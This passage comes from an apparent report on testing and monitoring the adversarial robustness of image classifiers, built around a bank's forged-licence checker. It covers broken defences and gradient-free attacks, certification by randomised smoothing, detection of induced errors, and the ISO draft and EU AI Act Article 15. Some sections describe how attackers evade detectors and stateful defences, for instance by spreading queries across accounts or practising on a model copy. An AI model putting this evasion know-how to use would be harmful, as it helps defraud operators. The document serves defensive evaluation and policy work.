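| Defence | Images and limit | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards typical ones before classifying it | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 75% | Below 10% |
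| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 47% | Below 47% |
| Image transformations that block gradient calculations | ImageNet, 2 steps | 15% | 0% |
| Random changes to each image | ImageNet, 2 steps | 36% | Below 1% |
| A network that tries to remove the attacker's changes | ImageNet, 2 steps | 75% | 0% |

Of the five defences, only adversarial training kept most of its measured resistance. The other four had mainly made errors harder to find. Most attacks find errors by following the model's gradient, and a defence can make that gradient useless without removing any errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

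The stronger attack did not need the gradient. It changed the image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compared the model's scores. It averaged many such comparisons to estimate which way to move the image, took a small step that way, and repeated the process. Because it measured how actual changes affected the scores, it could still make progress where the calculated gradient was misleading.

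These failures resembled that of adversarial logit pairing. Each original result was accurate for the one attack used, but it was wrongly treated as a property of the model.

### Adaptive evaluation and current practice

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide in response to this record. They ask testers to try as hard as possible to defeat the defence with an adaptive attack. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing rule in cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract it.

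The guide also lists signs that an attack is not working properly:

- An attack that takes many small steps does no better than one that takes a single step.
- A looser limit on the changes does not raise the success rate, or accuracy stays above the level of guessing even when the changes are very large.
- An attack that sees only the model's outputs beats one that uses its gradients, which suggests gradient masking.
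- Doubling the number of steps still uncovers many more errors.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list. They also want developers to release their code and trained models so that others can attack them. In one review of published defences, researchers took five times as long to rebuild the defences as to attack them.

Current practice is to run a standard set of attacks and then an adaptive one. Talluri describes the most common set, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. When its designers ran it on more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been reported for all but one, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings. But a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so passing the standard set is only a minimum requirement.

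Defences were still failing in 2025. One type of defence cleans each image with a diffusion model, which adds random noise and then removes it. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well. According to Talluri, earlier tests had calculated the gradients incorrectly and used too few random draws, and the defences failed once researchers corrected both mistakes.

The number of draws matters because an attacker can resubmit the same image. If a forged licence has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, the defence will usually reject it in a test that submits it only once. Over 50 attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Talluri proposes a standard of at least 50 draws for such defences, and considers the wider question of how to evaluate robustness unsettled.

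### A certificate for one forged licence

Certified robustness uses a proof instead of a search for errors. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, in which the system takes a vote over noisy copies of an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a change to the input such a system can withstand.

Suppose the bank wants a certificate for a forged licence that its checker correctly rejects. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.5$. The sample sizes and confidence level are the ones Cohen and colleagues used.

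1. The tester makes 100 noisy copies and finds that the most common answer is "forged".
2. The tester makes 100,000 new noisy copies, and the model labels 99,000 of them "forged".
3. These copies are only a sample, so the tester calculates a lower limit on the true share. With 99.9% confidence, it is at least 98.9%.
4. The certified distance is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.989)=0.5\times2.29\approx1.14$$

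If a forger alters this licence by a straight-line distance of less than 1.14, the smoothed system will still label it "forged". Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The proof works because a change of size $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. Among all the models that label 98.9% of the original copies "forged", the one that suffers most from this move has a flat boundary directly in its path. Even for that model, the share of "forged" answers is still

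$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.989)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is about 90% for a change of 0.5, 61% for a change of 1.0, and 50% for a change of 1.14, where the most common answer could change. Ford and colleagues used the same flat boundary to link errors in noise to the distance of the nearest error.

The third step uses the same kind of calculation as the test on 3,000 documents, but here the calculation remains valid against an attacker because the tester generates the noise. The copies are therefore independent draws from a known process, and the forger cannot influence them.

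The forger can still evade the certificate by making a larger change. Tilting the licence slightly alters nearly every pixel, and the total change easily exceeds 1.14 even though a clerk would hardly notice. The certificate also does not cover a different licence. The bank could certify each new document as it arrives, but a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the checker accepts a new forgery on 99% of noisy copies, that forgery gets the same certificate as a genuine licence.

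Smoothing can fail in smaller ways too. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a million certificates could include 1,000 false ones on average. The system also declines to answer when no label is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force it to decline with a change slightly smaller than the certified distance. A forger who could not get a licence accepted might still flood the bank's staff with cases to review.

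### What certificates cost

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for an answer without a certificate. Other methods avoid sampling, so their guarantees have no chance of sampling error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the model chooses between two labels by whether its score is above or below zero, and an image scores 0.6, then no change to the image smaller than 0.6 can reverse the answer.

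The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each method labelled correctly and could certify.

| Method | Certified distance | Accuracy on untouched images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a distance of 1.0, LipNeXt improved on the best earlier network of its kind by about 8 points but remained well below the older smoothing result. Neither method would suit a bank that needs a 0.1% error rate, unless its task is much easier than ImageNet.

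A certificate is useful alongside an attack-based test because the true robust accuracy lies between the two results. If a tester certifies 37% of images and an attack leaves 45% correct, the true figure is between 37% and 45%. If the results were 5% and 90%, the tester would know very little about the true figure.

Talluri reports that researchers found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks, so a certificate also depends on the software that produced it. For models that read both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies against limited changes to the image, but not against changes to the text. If the bank's checker also took typed instructions, an attacker could alter those instead of the picture.

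### Measures between the average and the worst case

Some testers compromise between the average and the worst case by estimating the probability that a random permitted change to a given input causes an error. They call the model robust on that input if this probability is below a threshold, such as one in 100,000. A threshold of zero would make this close to a worst-case test.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) lists this approach under "statistical reliability engineering". Rare errors take many trials to find. One solution is multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester draws 1,000 random changes, scores each by how close it brings the model to an error, and keeps the closest tenth. The tester then draws 1,000 new changes that are at least as close as those, keeps the closest tenth again, and continues. If the closest tenth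 in the sixth round are all errors, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The tester has used about 6,000 trials instead of several million.

This measure suits noise, blur and other disturbances that nobody controls. It also helps estimate the chance that an attacker who guesses blindly will succeed. If one change in a million works and the operator allows 1,000 attempts, that chance is about 0.1%. People who prefer controls around the model could use this estimate to choose a limit on attempts.

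This assumes that the attacker draws changes at random. An attacker who can see the model's scores can also run the splitting procedure and find the one-in-a-million error in about 6,000 attempts. An attacker with the model's gradients may need only a few steps. ISO's draft states that these methods can find examples of failure but cannot give the guarantees of a formal proof.

### Risk bounds for a declared set of changes

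An attack-based test gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a cautious buyer wants a lower limit. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) derives both limits from the training data, without a separate test set.

The main example from Campi and colleagues is a model that predicts a band of likely values for a number. The user first specifies a region around each data point that contains every altered version an attacker might produce. The model fails on a point if any part of its region lies outside the band. Campi and colleagues count the training points on which the model fails, then add the points that touch the edge of the band during training. The second group shows how closely the model fits its training data. If the total is $s$ out of $N$ points, the risk lies in an interval around $s/N$, and the interval narrows as $N$ grows.

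They applied this to NASA flight tests of a small remotely piloted aircraft. The model, trained on 1,350 points, predicted lift from the aircraft's angles to the airflow. The count was 16 without an attacker and 108 with one. With 99.99% confidence, the ordinary risk was between 0.27% and 3.17%, and the adversarial risk was between 4.8% and 12.0%. Even the upper bound on the ordinary risk would have been too low for the declared attacks. When the researchers trained a second model to allow for these attacks, its band was 18% wider and its adversarial risk was at most 2.93%.

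The test used differences between flights in place of an actual attack on the aircraft, and the researchers had to approximate the adversarial error rate by multiplying the rate on four new flights by four. The result, about 7.7%, was within the predicted interval, but they acknowledge that the approximation could be too high or too low.

The bounds hold for any distribution of data, provided that the data points are independent draws from it. They no longer apply if an attacker makes a change beyond the declared region, or chooses the starting point instead of taking whichever one arises. If the model fails somewhere in the regions around 8% of points, an attacker who can choose the point will pick one of those and succeed every time. The bounds also require a convex training problem, in which any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. Support vector methods meet this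 condition, but the deep networks in most image classifiers do not.

### The state of the testing standard

Companies that want an agreed procedure will find only part of one in ISO/IEC 24029-3, a December 2025 draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO records, and the ISO catalogue lists it as under development, so its wording may change. The part on formal methods, which ISO (2023) has already published, distinguishes between demonstrating robustness with statistics and proving it.

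The draft requires an organisation to describe the conditions in which it will use the system, list the disturbances it expects, and set and justify a pass mark before the test. It also requires regular retesting in operation, more often where the risk is higher. Because the organisation chooses the pass mark, a buyer told that a product passed would still need to ask what the mark was.

The draft ISO standard's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness has the tester apply changes up to a fixed maximum and report how often the model is wrong. The first method it suggests is the single-step fast gradient sign method. Carlini and colleagues say nobody should rely on it alone, because many defences resist it almost perfectly but still fail against other attacks. The clause does not require an adaptive attack. If ISO adopts it unchanged, a supplier could follow it and publish a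 figure as misleading as those disproved in 2018.

### A test statement that a deployer could publish

A deployer can avoid this problem by publishing the test conditions with the result. The statement below, for the bank's document checker, uses invented figures and draws on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System and date | Document checker, version 4.2, including image resizing and the acceptance threshold. The bank tested it in October 2026. |
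| Ordinary error rate | The checker was wrong on 18 of 20,000 documents drawn at random from August submissions: 0.09%, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.14%. It wrongly accepted 3 and wrongly rejected 15. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants the checker to accept a forged licence, and knows its design, parameters and defences. In test A, the attacker may change each pixel value of an existing forgery by up to 8 steps out of 255. In test B, the attacker may submit any image, up to 50 times. |
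| Attack effort | An outside team spent 400 hours on test A. It ran four standard attacks and one designed for this checker, with 1,000 steps and 10 random starts per document. Doubling the steps fooled the checker on 3 more documents, which the result includes. In test B, 12 document-fraud specialists worked for 20 hours each. |
| Robust accuracy | Test A: at most 61%. The checker rejected 985 of 1,000 forgeries before the attack and 610 after it. Test B: 3 of the 12 specialists produced a forgery that the checker accepted. A better attack could lower both results. |
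| Not tested | Passports, licence designs issued after August 2026, attackers with more than 50 attempts in test B, tampering with the customer's camera, and the staff review that follows acceptance. No part of the result is certified. |

Without the words "at most", a reader might take 61% as a guarantee. The row on effort lets the reader compare the work that went into the test with what a real forger might put in. A forger who expects to gain $500 is unlikely to match 400 hours of expert work, but a criminal group expecting millions could exceed it. Test B is also much closer than test A to what the bank's attackers are likely to do, although it cannot produce as precise a number.

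The bank should include the last row, because without it a reader would assume that the 61% also covers passports. Some banks will worry that the row shows forgers where to look. To reduce that risk, the bank could describe the gaps in broad terms and give the details to auditors. It has no reason to publish the three successful forgeries.

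## Whether induced errors can be monitored separately

A forger can change methods after the bank has finished testing, so the bank also has to monitor its document checker in use. Ordinary monitoring tracks the error rate on a labelled sample, changes in the inputs, and the model's confidence. These are averages over many documents, so a small number of forgeries can leave them almost unchanged. If the checker receives a million documents a day and 100 of them are forgeries made to fool it, its overall error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points even if all 100 succeed.

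### Why averages miss a small stream of forgeries

If staff check 2,000 random documents a day, the sample will contain a forgery on only about 18% of days, and staff then have to recognise it. Correct labels for systems in use are also often late, expensive or unavailable, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three expert workshops and 87 papers for NIST. For example, the bank may learn that a licence was forged only when the borrower stops paying.

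Drift is a change in the inputs a system receives, for example because customers have bought phones with different cameras. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect drift in sets of small images. Their best method ran the classifier on old and new images and compared its scores for each category with a statistical test. When a simulated change affected 10% of the images, this method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000. The bank's forgeries make up 0.01% of its documents, a thousandth of that 10% share.

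Some of the simulated changes were adversarial, but Rabanser and colleagues did not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks, because very different inputs can produce the same scores. Their tests also flagged a harmless difference in the standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right than those in the test set.

If the checker normally accepts 95% of a million documents a day, chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 218 in either direction, so an extra 100 acceptances would go unnoticed. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports better results for groups of adversarial images, but its test still needed about 50 of them to detect one kind of attack on handwritten digits. The bank could assemble such a group only if it already had some way to pick out the forgeries.

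Average confidence is even less useful. If ordinary documents score 97% on average and the forger submits only forgeries that score 99%, the daily average rises by 0.0002 percentage points, which would make the checker look very slightly more reliable.

### Detectors that inspect one input at a time

Many researchers have tried to build a detector that looks at a single input and rejects it if someone has tampered with it. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this is not much easier than labelling the altered input correctly, even though the detector does not have to work out what the original showed.

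In the proof, a detector is robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance $\varepsilon$. Anyone who had such a detector could use it to build a classifier that resists changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ without rejecting anything:

1. An attacker alters an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$.
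2. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, that label is correct, and the classifier uses it.
3. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original $x$ is in that range.
4. Whatever image it finds is within $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The classifier uses that label.

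The search would take far too long on a real network for this method to produce a practical classifier. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A strong claim about a detector should therefore surprise us as much as the matching claim about a classifier. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at the eight-step limit implies a classifier with 90% at a four-step limit. The best classifier of the time reached about 79% without extra training data.

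Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied that it was possible to build classifiers far better than any that existed, and later attacks completely defeated many of these detectors. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025), two researchers bypassed ten detection methods in a single study. Operators should therefore assume that the published detection rate for such a detector applies only to attackers who do not know the detector is there.

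The proof concerns small changes to an input and uses only the input itself, so it doesn't limit what an operator can learn from the sender's identity or earlier submissions.

### Patterns across a user's queries

An attacker who can only query a model usually sends many slightly different versions of the same input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual defence, which is to store past queries and reject any new query that is too similar to an earlier one, or ban the account that sent it. One such system, Blacklight, has cut the success rate of some attacks to as low as 0%.

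Harmless inputs can also resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) compared Blacklight with its own method on sequences of 50 images. Each dataset was tested with 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, which consisted of unrelated images, noisy copies of one image, or camera stills.

| Detector | Attacks flagged, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Harmless sequences flagged, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
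|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100% / 100% | 66% / 63% |
| Blacklight, tuned for overall accuracy | 53% / 41% | 0% / 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The method combines a search for similar queries with a check on the order of the model's scores. The search uses secret random values so that an attacker cannot predict which queries will match. The check works because an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores are correlated over time, while the scores for camera stills should not be. On average, the method identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, two of the attacks needed at least 20,000 queries to succeed.

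These are laboratory results on prepared sequences. Even if the 300 harmless sequences had been a random sample of real traffic, finding no false alarms among them would still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 1%. In another test, Lee and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary images and camera stills and reported a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight's default settings. They define that rate in one place as a share of harmless queries and in another as a share of alarms, so a bank could not use it to predict its own workload.

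Attackers who know about a similarity check can adapt to it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that they can adjust their changes so that no two queries are too similar, and Lee and colleagues bypassed Blacklight. When they ran an existing adaptive attack against the first stage of their own method, the attack had not succeeded after 50,000 queries. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the designers' own test.

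An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that an earlier detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. A persistent attacker could therefore continue the attack from other accounts.

These systems detect the search for an error, so they miss an attacker who searches elsewhere or finishes quickly. Lee and colleagues' method needs at least 15 similar queries to judge a sequence, and would not detect a forger who succeeds on the tenth attempt or who practised at home on a copy of the model. When the forger then submits the finished template many times, the copies look alike but their scores no longer show trial and error, so the method might treat them as harmless. The bank would still need a simple rule against repeats, such as the limit of ten uses per template.

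### Other models, physical evidence and losses

If an adversarial input fools one model, a second model can expose the error by classifying the input correctly. At the transfer rates Szegedy and colleagues measured between digit classifiers, a second model would have exposed from 13% to 98% of the errors.

Two models can disagree on an ordinary document only if at least one of them is wrong. If each gets 0.1% of ordinary documents wrong, they disagree on at most 0.2%, or 2,000 a day. Suppose all 100 forgeries fool the first model and, as in the earlier example, 60% of those also fool the second. The models disagree on the other 40, so forgeries cause about 2% of the day's 2,040 alarms. If the forger can test against both models first, forgeries will cause none of the alarms.

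When a system also checks evidence from a camera or an account, an attacker has to fake more than the picture. In the second half of 2020, according to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented images and videos of someone else. This count comes from a live system, but it leaves out the attempts that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences through the checks while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Laboratory tests of physical checks, such as Android's, do give a rate, but only for the kinds of fake that testers tried.

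Complaints and losses can reveal attacks that every other signal missed, because using them does not require guessing the attacker's method. But they arrive late, and most complaints are about wrong rejections. Unpaid loans reveal some accepted forgeries, but most borrowers who stop paying have not forged anything, so this signal produces many false alarms.

The bank can measure its detection rate by submitting test forgeries to the live system. If its signals catch 45 of 60 test forgeries, the rate is about 75%. If they also catch 60 real forgeries in the same period, forgers probably sent about 80. The estimate fails if real forgers use methods that the test forgeries don't cover.

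### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Take the bank's million documents, 100 of them forged, and a detector that catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{100\times0.95}{100\times0.95+999{,}900\times0.01}=\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx0.94\%$$

At five minutes per alarm, the bank would need more than 100 full-time staff to find 95 forgeries. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless documents.

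The bank can improve this share by combining signals or reviewing only costly decisions. In the table, a second detector catches 80% of forgeries and also has a 1% false-alarm rate. Large loans account for 20,000 of the million documents and 60 of the 100 forgeries.

| Which alarms staff review | Forgeries found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms from the first detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
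| Alarms from either detector | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Only when both detectors agree, if their mistakes are independent | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| Only when both agree, if 20% of the first detector's false alarms also trigger the second | 76 | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| Alarms from the first detector on large loans | 57 | 199 | 22% |

Requiring both detectors to agree helps much only if their false alarms have different causes. If a blurred scan triggers false alarms in both, most of the benefit disappears. Lee and colleagues' two signals work well together because the harmless lookalikes that trigger the similarity check usually pass the check on score order.

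Reviewing only large loans takes about 21 hours of staff time a day and finds more than half the forgeries. It misses all 40 forgeries on smaller loans, and forgers who learn of the rule will apply for smaller amounts. The bank may accept that, because forgers then earn less from each successful forgery.

A first filter can also raise the share of attacks among the inputs that staff examine. NIST reports that researchers found 100 adversarial pages, or about 2%, among 4,600 that the commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain. If a detector with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate checked those pages, it would raise 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, so about 68% of its alarms would be real. It would still miss any adversarial pages that the first filter had not marked uncertain.

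### What auditors want operators to record

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) list what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from the 74 studies they kept. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81.2% of all the ratings expressed agreement. After the survey they added a 44th requirement, on models, data and services from outside suppliers.

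Under the monitoring requirement, which 81.25% of the practitioners supported, operators must track chosen indicators of robustness, set alarm thresholds in advance, and reassess the system when its data, behaviour or threats change. The requirement lists signs of deliberate manipulation alongside worsening performance and unusual outputs as things to watch. A person should check an automated alert before treating it as evidence that robustness has declined.

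Under the logging requirement, which had 84.38% support, the operator should keep records of the inputs, outputs, model version, settings and alerts so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. The operator should keep these records for a set period and protect them from alteration. Under another requirement with the same support, auditors should reproduce selected failures and check whether the cause lies in the model, other software, an outside service or the people using the system. They should also report any of these connections they cannot test.

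Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so the ratings show only that practitioners find them sensible. About 81% of the respondents had at most three years' experience assessing or auditing robustness, and only 23% had monitored robustness after deployment. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that people may readily agree with anything that sounds as desirable as robustness. The requirements set no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a bank could meet them with a detector that catches very little.

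### One monitoring process or two

Rao and colleagues list functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, separately from security monitoring, which detects vulnerabilities to attack and misuse. They note that their categories overlap and share many difficulties, including cost, poor incident reporting and a lack of trusted methods.

One argument for a single process is that whoever finds a failure does not yet know its cause. Staff who see a wrongly accepted licence need the same records whether a forger or a faulty scanner was responsible, and those records may be spread across several systems. If the processes were separate, two teams could each assume that the other was handling the case. Rao and colleagues also report that cybersecurity teams may lack the expertise to identify an attack on an AI system, so they need help from the engineers who know the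 model.

One argument for separate processes is that ordinary and induced errors require different samples. A random sample measures the ordinary error rate, while a search for attacks targets suspicious documents, and combining the two distorts that rate. Suppose a random sample of 2,000 documents contains 2 errors. If the bank then adds 500 suspicious documents and finds errors in half of them, the combined error rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The two kinds of error also require different responses. Engineers can retrain the checker to recognise a new licence design and tell customers what went wrong, but after an attack the bank may need to block accounts within minutes and keep its detection method secret.

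Rao and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements. These arguments favour keeping one set of logs and one place to report failures, with separate counts and responses for accidental and induced errors. The bank would then be storing images of its customers' licences, which creates a privacy problem that participants in the NIST workshops also raised. It could keep only a short digital fingerprint of most documents, which is enough to spot exact copies, and save the full image when it suspects a failure.

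### Deciding whether a failure was accidental or induced

After a failure, the bank could work through these steps:

1. Save the document, the checker's answer and score, the model version and settings, and the account's history.
2. Submit the document again to the same version. If the error does not recur, look for a fault elsewhere, such as in the software that resizes images.
3. Look for the same error among unrelated customers. A new licence design or a faulty scanner will affect people who gain nothing from the mistake.
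4. Look for signs of a search, such as earlier near-copies, scores that rise from one attempt to the next, or several accounts that share a device.
5. Ask the issuing authority whether the document is genuine, and find out who benefited from the error.
6. Record the error as induced if the evidence shows that someone chose or altered the document to get it past the checker. Record it as accidental if the evidence supports an ordinary cause, and as unknown in all other cases.

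The bank should not assume an error was accidental just because it finds no sign of a search, since a forger may have practised elsewhere. Finding a fault in the model doesn't prove the error was accidental either, because attackers exploit ordinary faults.

Some cases will stay unresolved. Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a valid result when the evidence cannot support even a rough estimate, and a bank can do the same for a single failure. The bank should record the evidence for each explanation, which logs are missing, if any, and what new information would reopen the case.

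The bank can then report its induced errors as a range. Suppose it investigates 40 failures in a month and finds that 25 were accidental, 5 were induced and 10 had no known cause. Between 5 and 15 were induced, or 12.5% to 37.5%. If it counted the unknown cases as accidents, it would report only 12.5%, and it could lower that figure further by keeping worse records.

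## Who answers for an induced error

A bank that has sorted its failures by cause still has to settle who bears the loss. If a faulty scanner made the document checker accept an invalid licence, the bank can seek compensation from the company that supplied the checker. If a forger caused the same mistake, the forger is also to blame, and people disagree about how much that should change what everyone else owes.

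Some argue that liability for an error should change considerably when an attacker caused it. An attack has a culprit, so they think the law should define separate duties for the supplier that builds the model, the business that uses it and the attacker. The supplier can make the model harder to fool, but only the business can block an account. Without a clear division of duties, the supplier and the business may each rely on the other to deal with attacks.

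The opposing argument starts with the person harmed. A patient whose tumour the software missed cannot see the logs and cannot tell whether a noisy scanner or an attacker caused the error. On this view, the patient should not have to prove which it was, and the seller must not be able to use an attack as an excuse for a weak product.

The burden of proof affects how many customers are compensated. Of the bank's 40 failures, 5 were induced and 10 had no known cause. Suppose each failure harmed a different customer, and the supplier was not liable for failures caused by attacks. If customers had to prove that no attack took place, 15 of them would get nothing. If the supplier had to prove that one did, only 5 would get nothing. The first rule would also reward a supplier for keeping poor records, since it would owe nothing for unexplained failures.

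The European Union's rules for building AI systems distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary ones, but its rules on compensation mostly ignore the difference.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit assessment, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

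The duties in Article 15 of the EU AI Act fall mainly on the provider. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but sets no numerical thresholds. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a related duty in Article 13 to include information about robustness and cybersecurity and their limitations. A provider that stated only an ordinary error rate would therefore be giving buyers too little information.

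Paragraphs 4 and 5 deal with two sources of failure:

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failure | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, in particular from its interaction with people or other systems | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the system's use, outputs or performance through its vulnerabilities |
| Standard | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
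| Measures | Technical and organisational, which may include backups and fail-safe plans | Technical, and appropriate to the circumstances and the risks |
| Specific problems | Biased outputs that feed back into a system that is still learning | Poisoned training data or components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, "model flaws" |

Where appropriate, the measures under paragraph 5 must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. A provider that hardened its model but could not detect an attack would probably not meet this requirement.

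In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 4 as requiring non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 as requiring adversarial robustness, terms that machine-learning researchers already use. In a high-risk system, a fault like the one in the bank's scanner would come under paragraph 4 and a forger's attack under paragraph 5. On this reading, lawmakers have sided with those who treat induced errors as a separate property, at least in system design.

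Nolte and colleagues also find gaps in the wording. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which allows for imperfection. Paragraph 5 has no such qualifier, so read literally, it could require that no attack ever succeed, a standard that no known image classifier meets. Its reference to appropriate solutions softens this requirement, but it is unclear by how much. Even a provider whose model matched the most robust one on CIFAR-10 could not tell from either paragraph whether the model was robust enough.

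Another gap is that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also covers organisational measures. Many controls outside the model, such as staff review, are organisational. A provider that relied on them could struggle to show compliance, even if those controls reduced the risk more than adversarial training would.

The Act doesn't define "model flaws" either. If the term means any weakness an attacker can use, and if Gilmer and colleagues are right that attackers exploit ordinary errors, then it covers those errors too. The boundary between the two paragraphs would then be hard to find.

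Nolte and colleagues see a conflict between Article 15(5) of the AI Act and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include unintended events and circumstances, while Article 15(5) concerns attempts by third parties.

Technical standards could settle some of this, but those meant to support the AI Act are late. Talluri lists a more general European standard, ETSI EN 304 223 (2025), which sets out 13 security principles for five phases of an AI system's life. Providers can use it in the meantime, but following it does not by itself prove that a system meets Article 15.

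### The new start dates

The late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) applies Article 15 from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. The original deadline for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

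Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A provider of any other system could therefore release a weak model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and perhaps never have to meet Article 15. This exemption makes more sense for accidental errors than for induced ones, since attackers will keep finding new ways to fool an unchanged model.

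The rules for products may change again. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the products that Article 15 covers directly and left the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules. Medical devices are still covered directly, although LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed a similar move for them in December 2025.

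The bank's document checker may fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit assessment but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A model that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that only looks for forged licences probably isn't. If the checker isn't high-risk, the bank's contract with its supplier mostly determines how well it must resist forgers.

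### An applicant who games the system

A hacker who breaks into a hiring system is plainly an "unauthorised third party". It is less clear whether the phrase covers someone who tampers only with their own application, such as the job applicants who probed a recruitment system in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

There is a case for leaving the applicants out. The employer invited applications, so they had permission to use the system. They are also the people it assesses, which makes "third party" an odd description.

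But "unauthorised" may refer to what someone does to the output, and nobody authorised the applicants to manipulate their ranking. Paragraph 5 also covers inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", whoever designs them. The narrow reading would make the paragraph much less useful, because most people who fool classifiers use channels open to anyone, as forgers do when they upload documents and spammers do when they send email. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 15 broadly, as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get around a system's safeguards.

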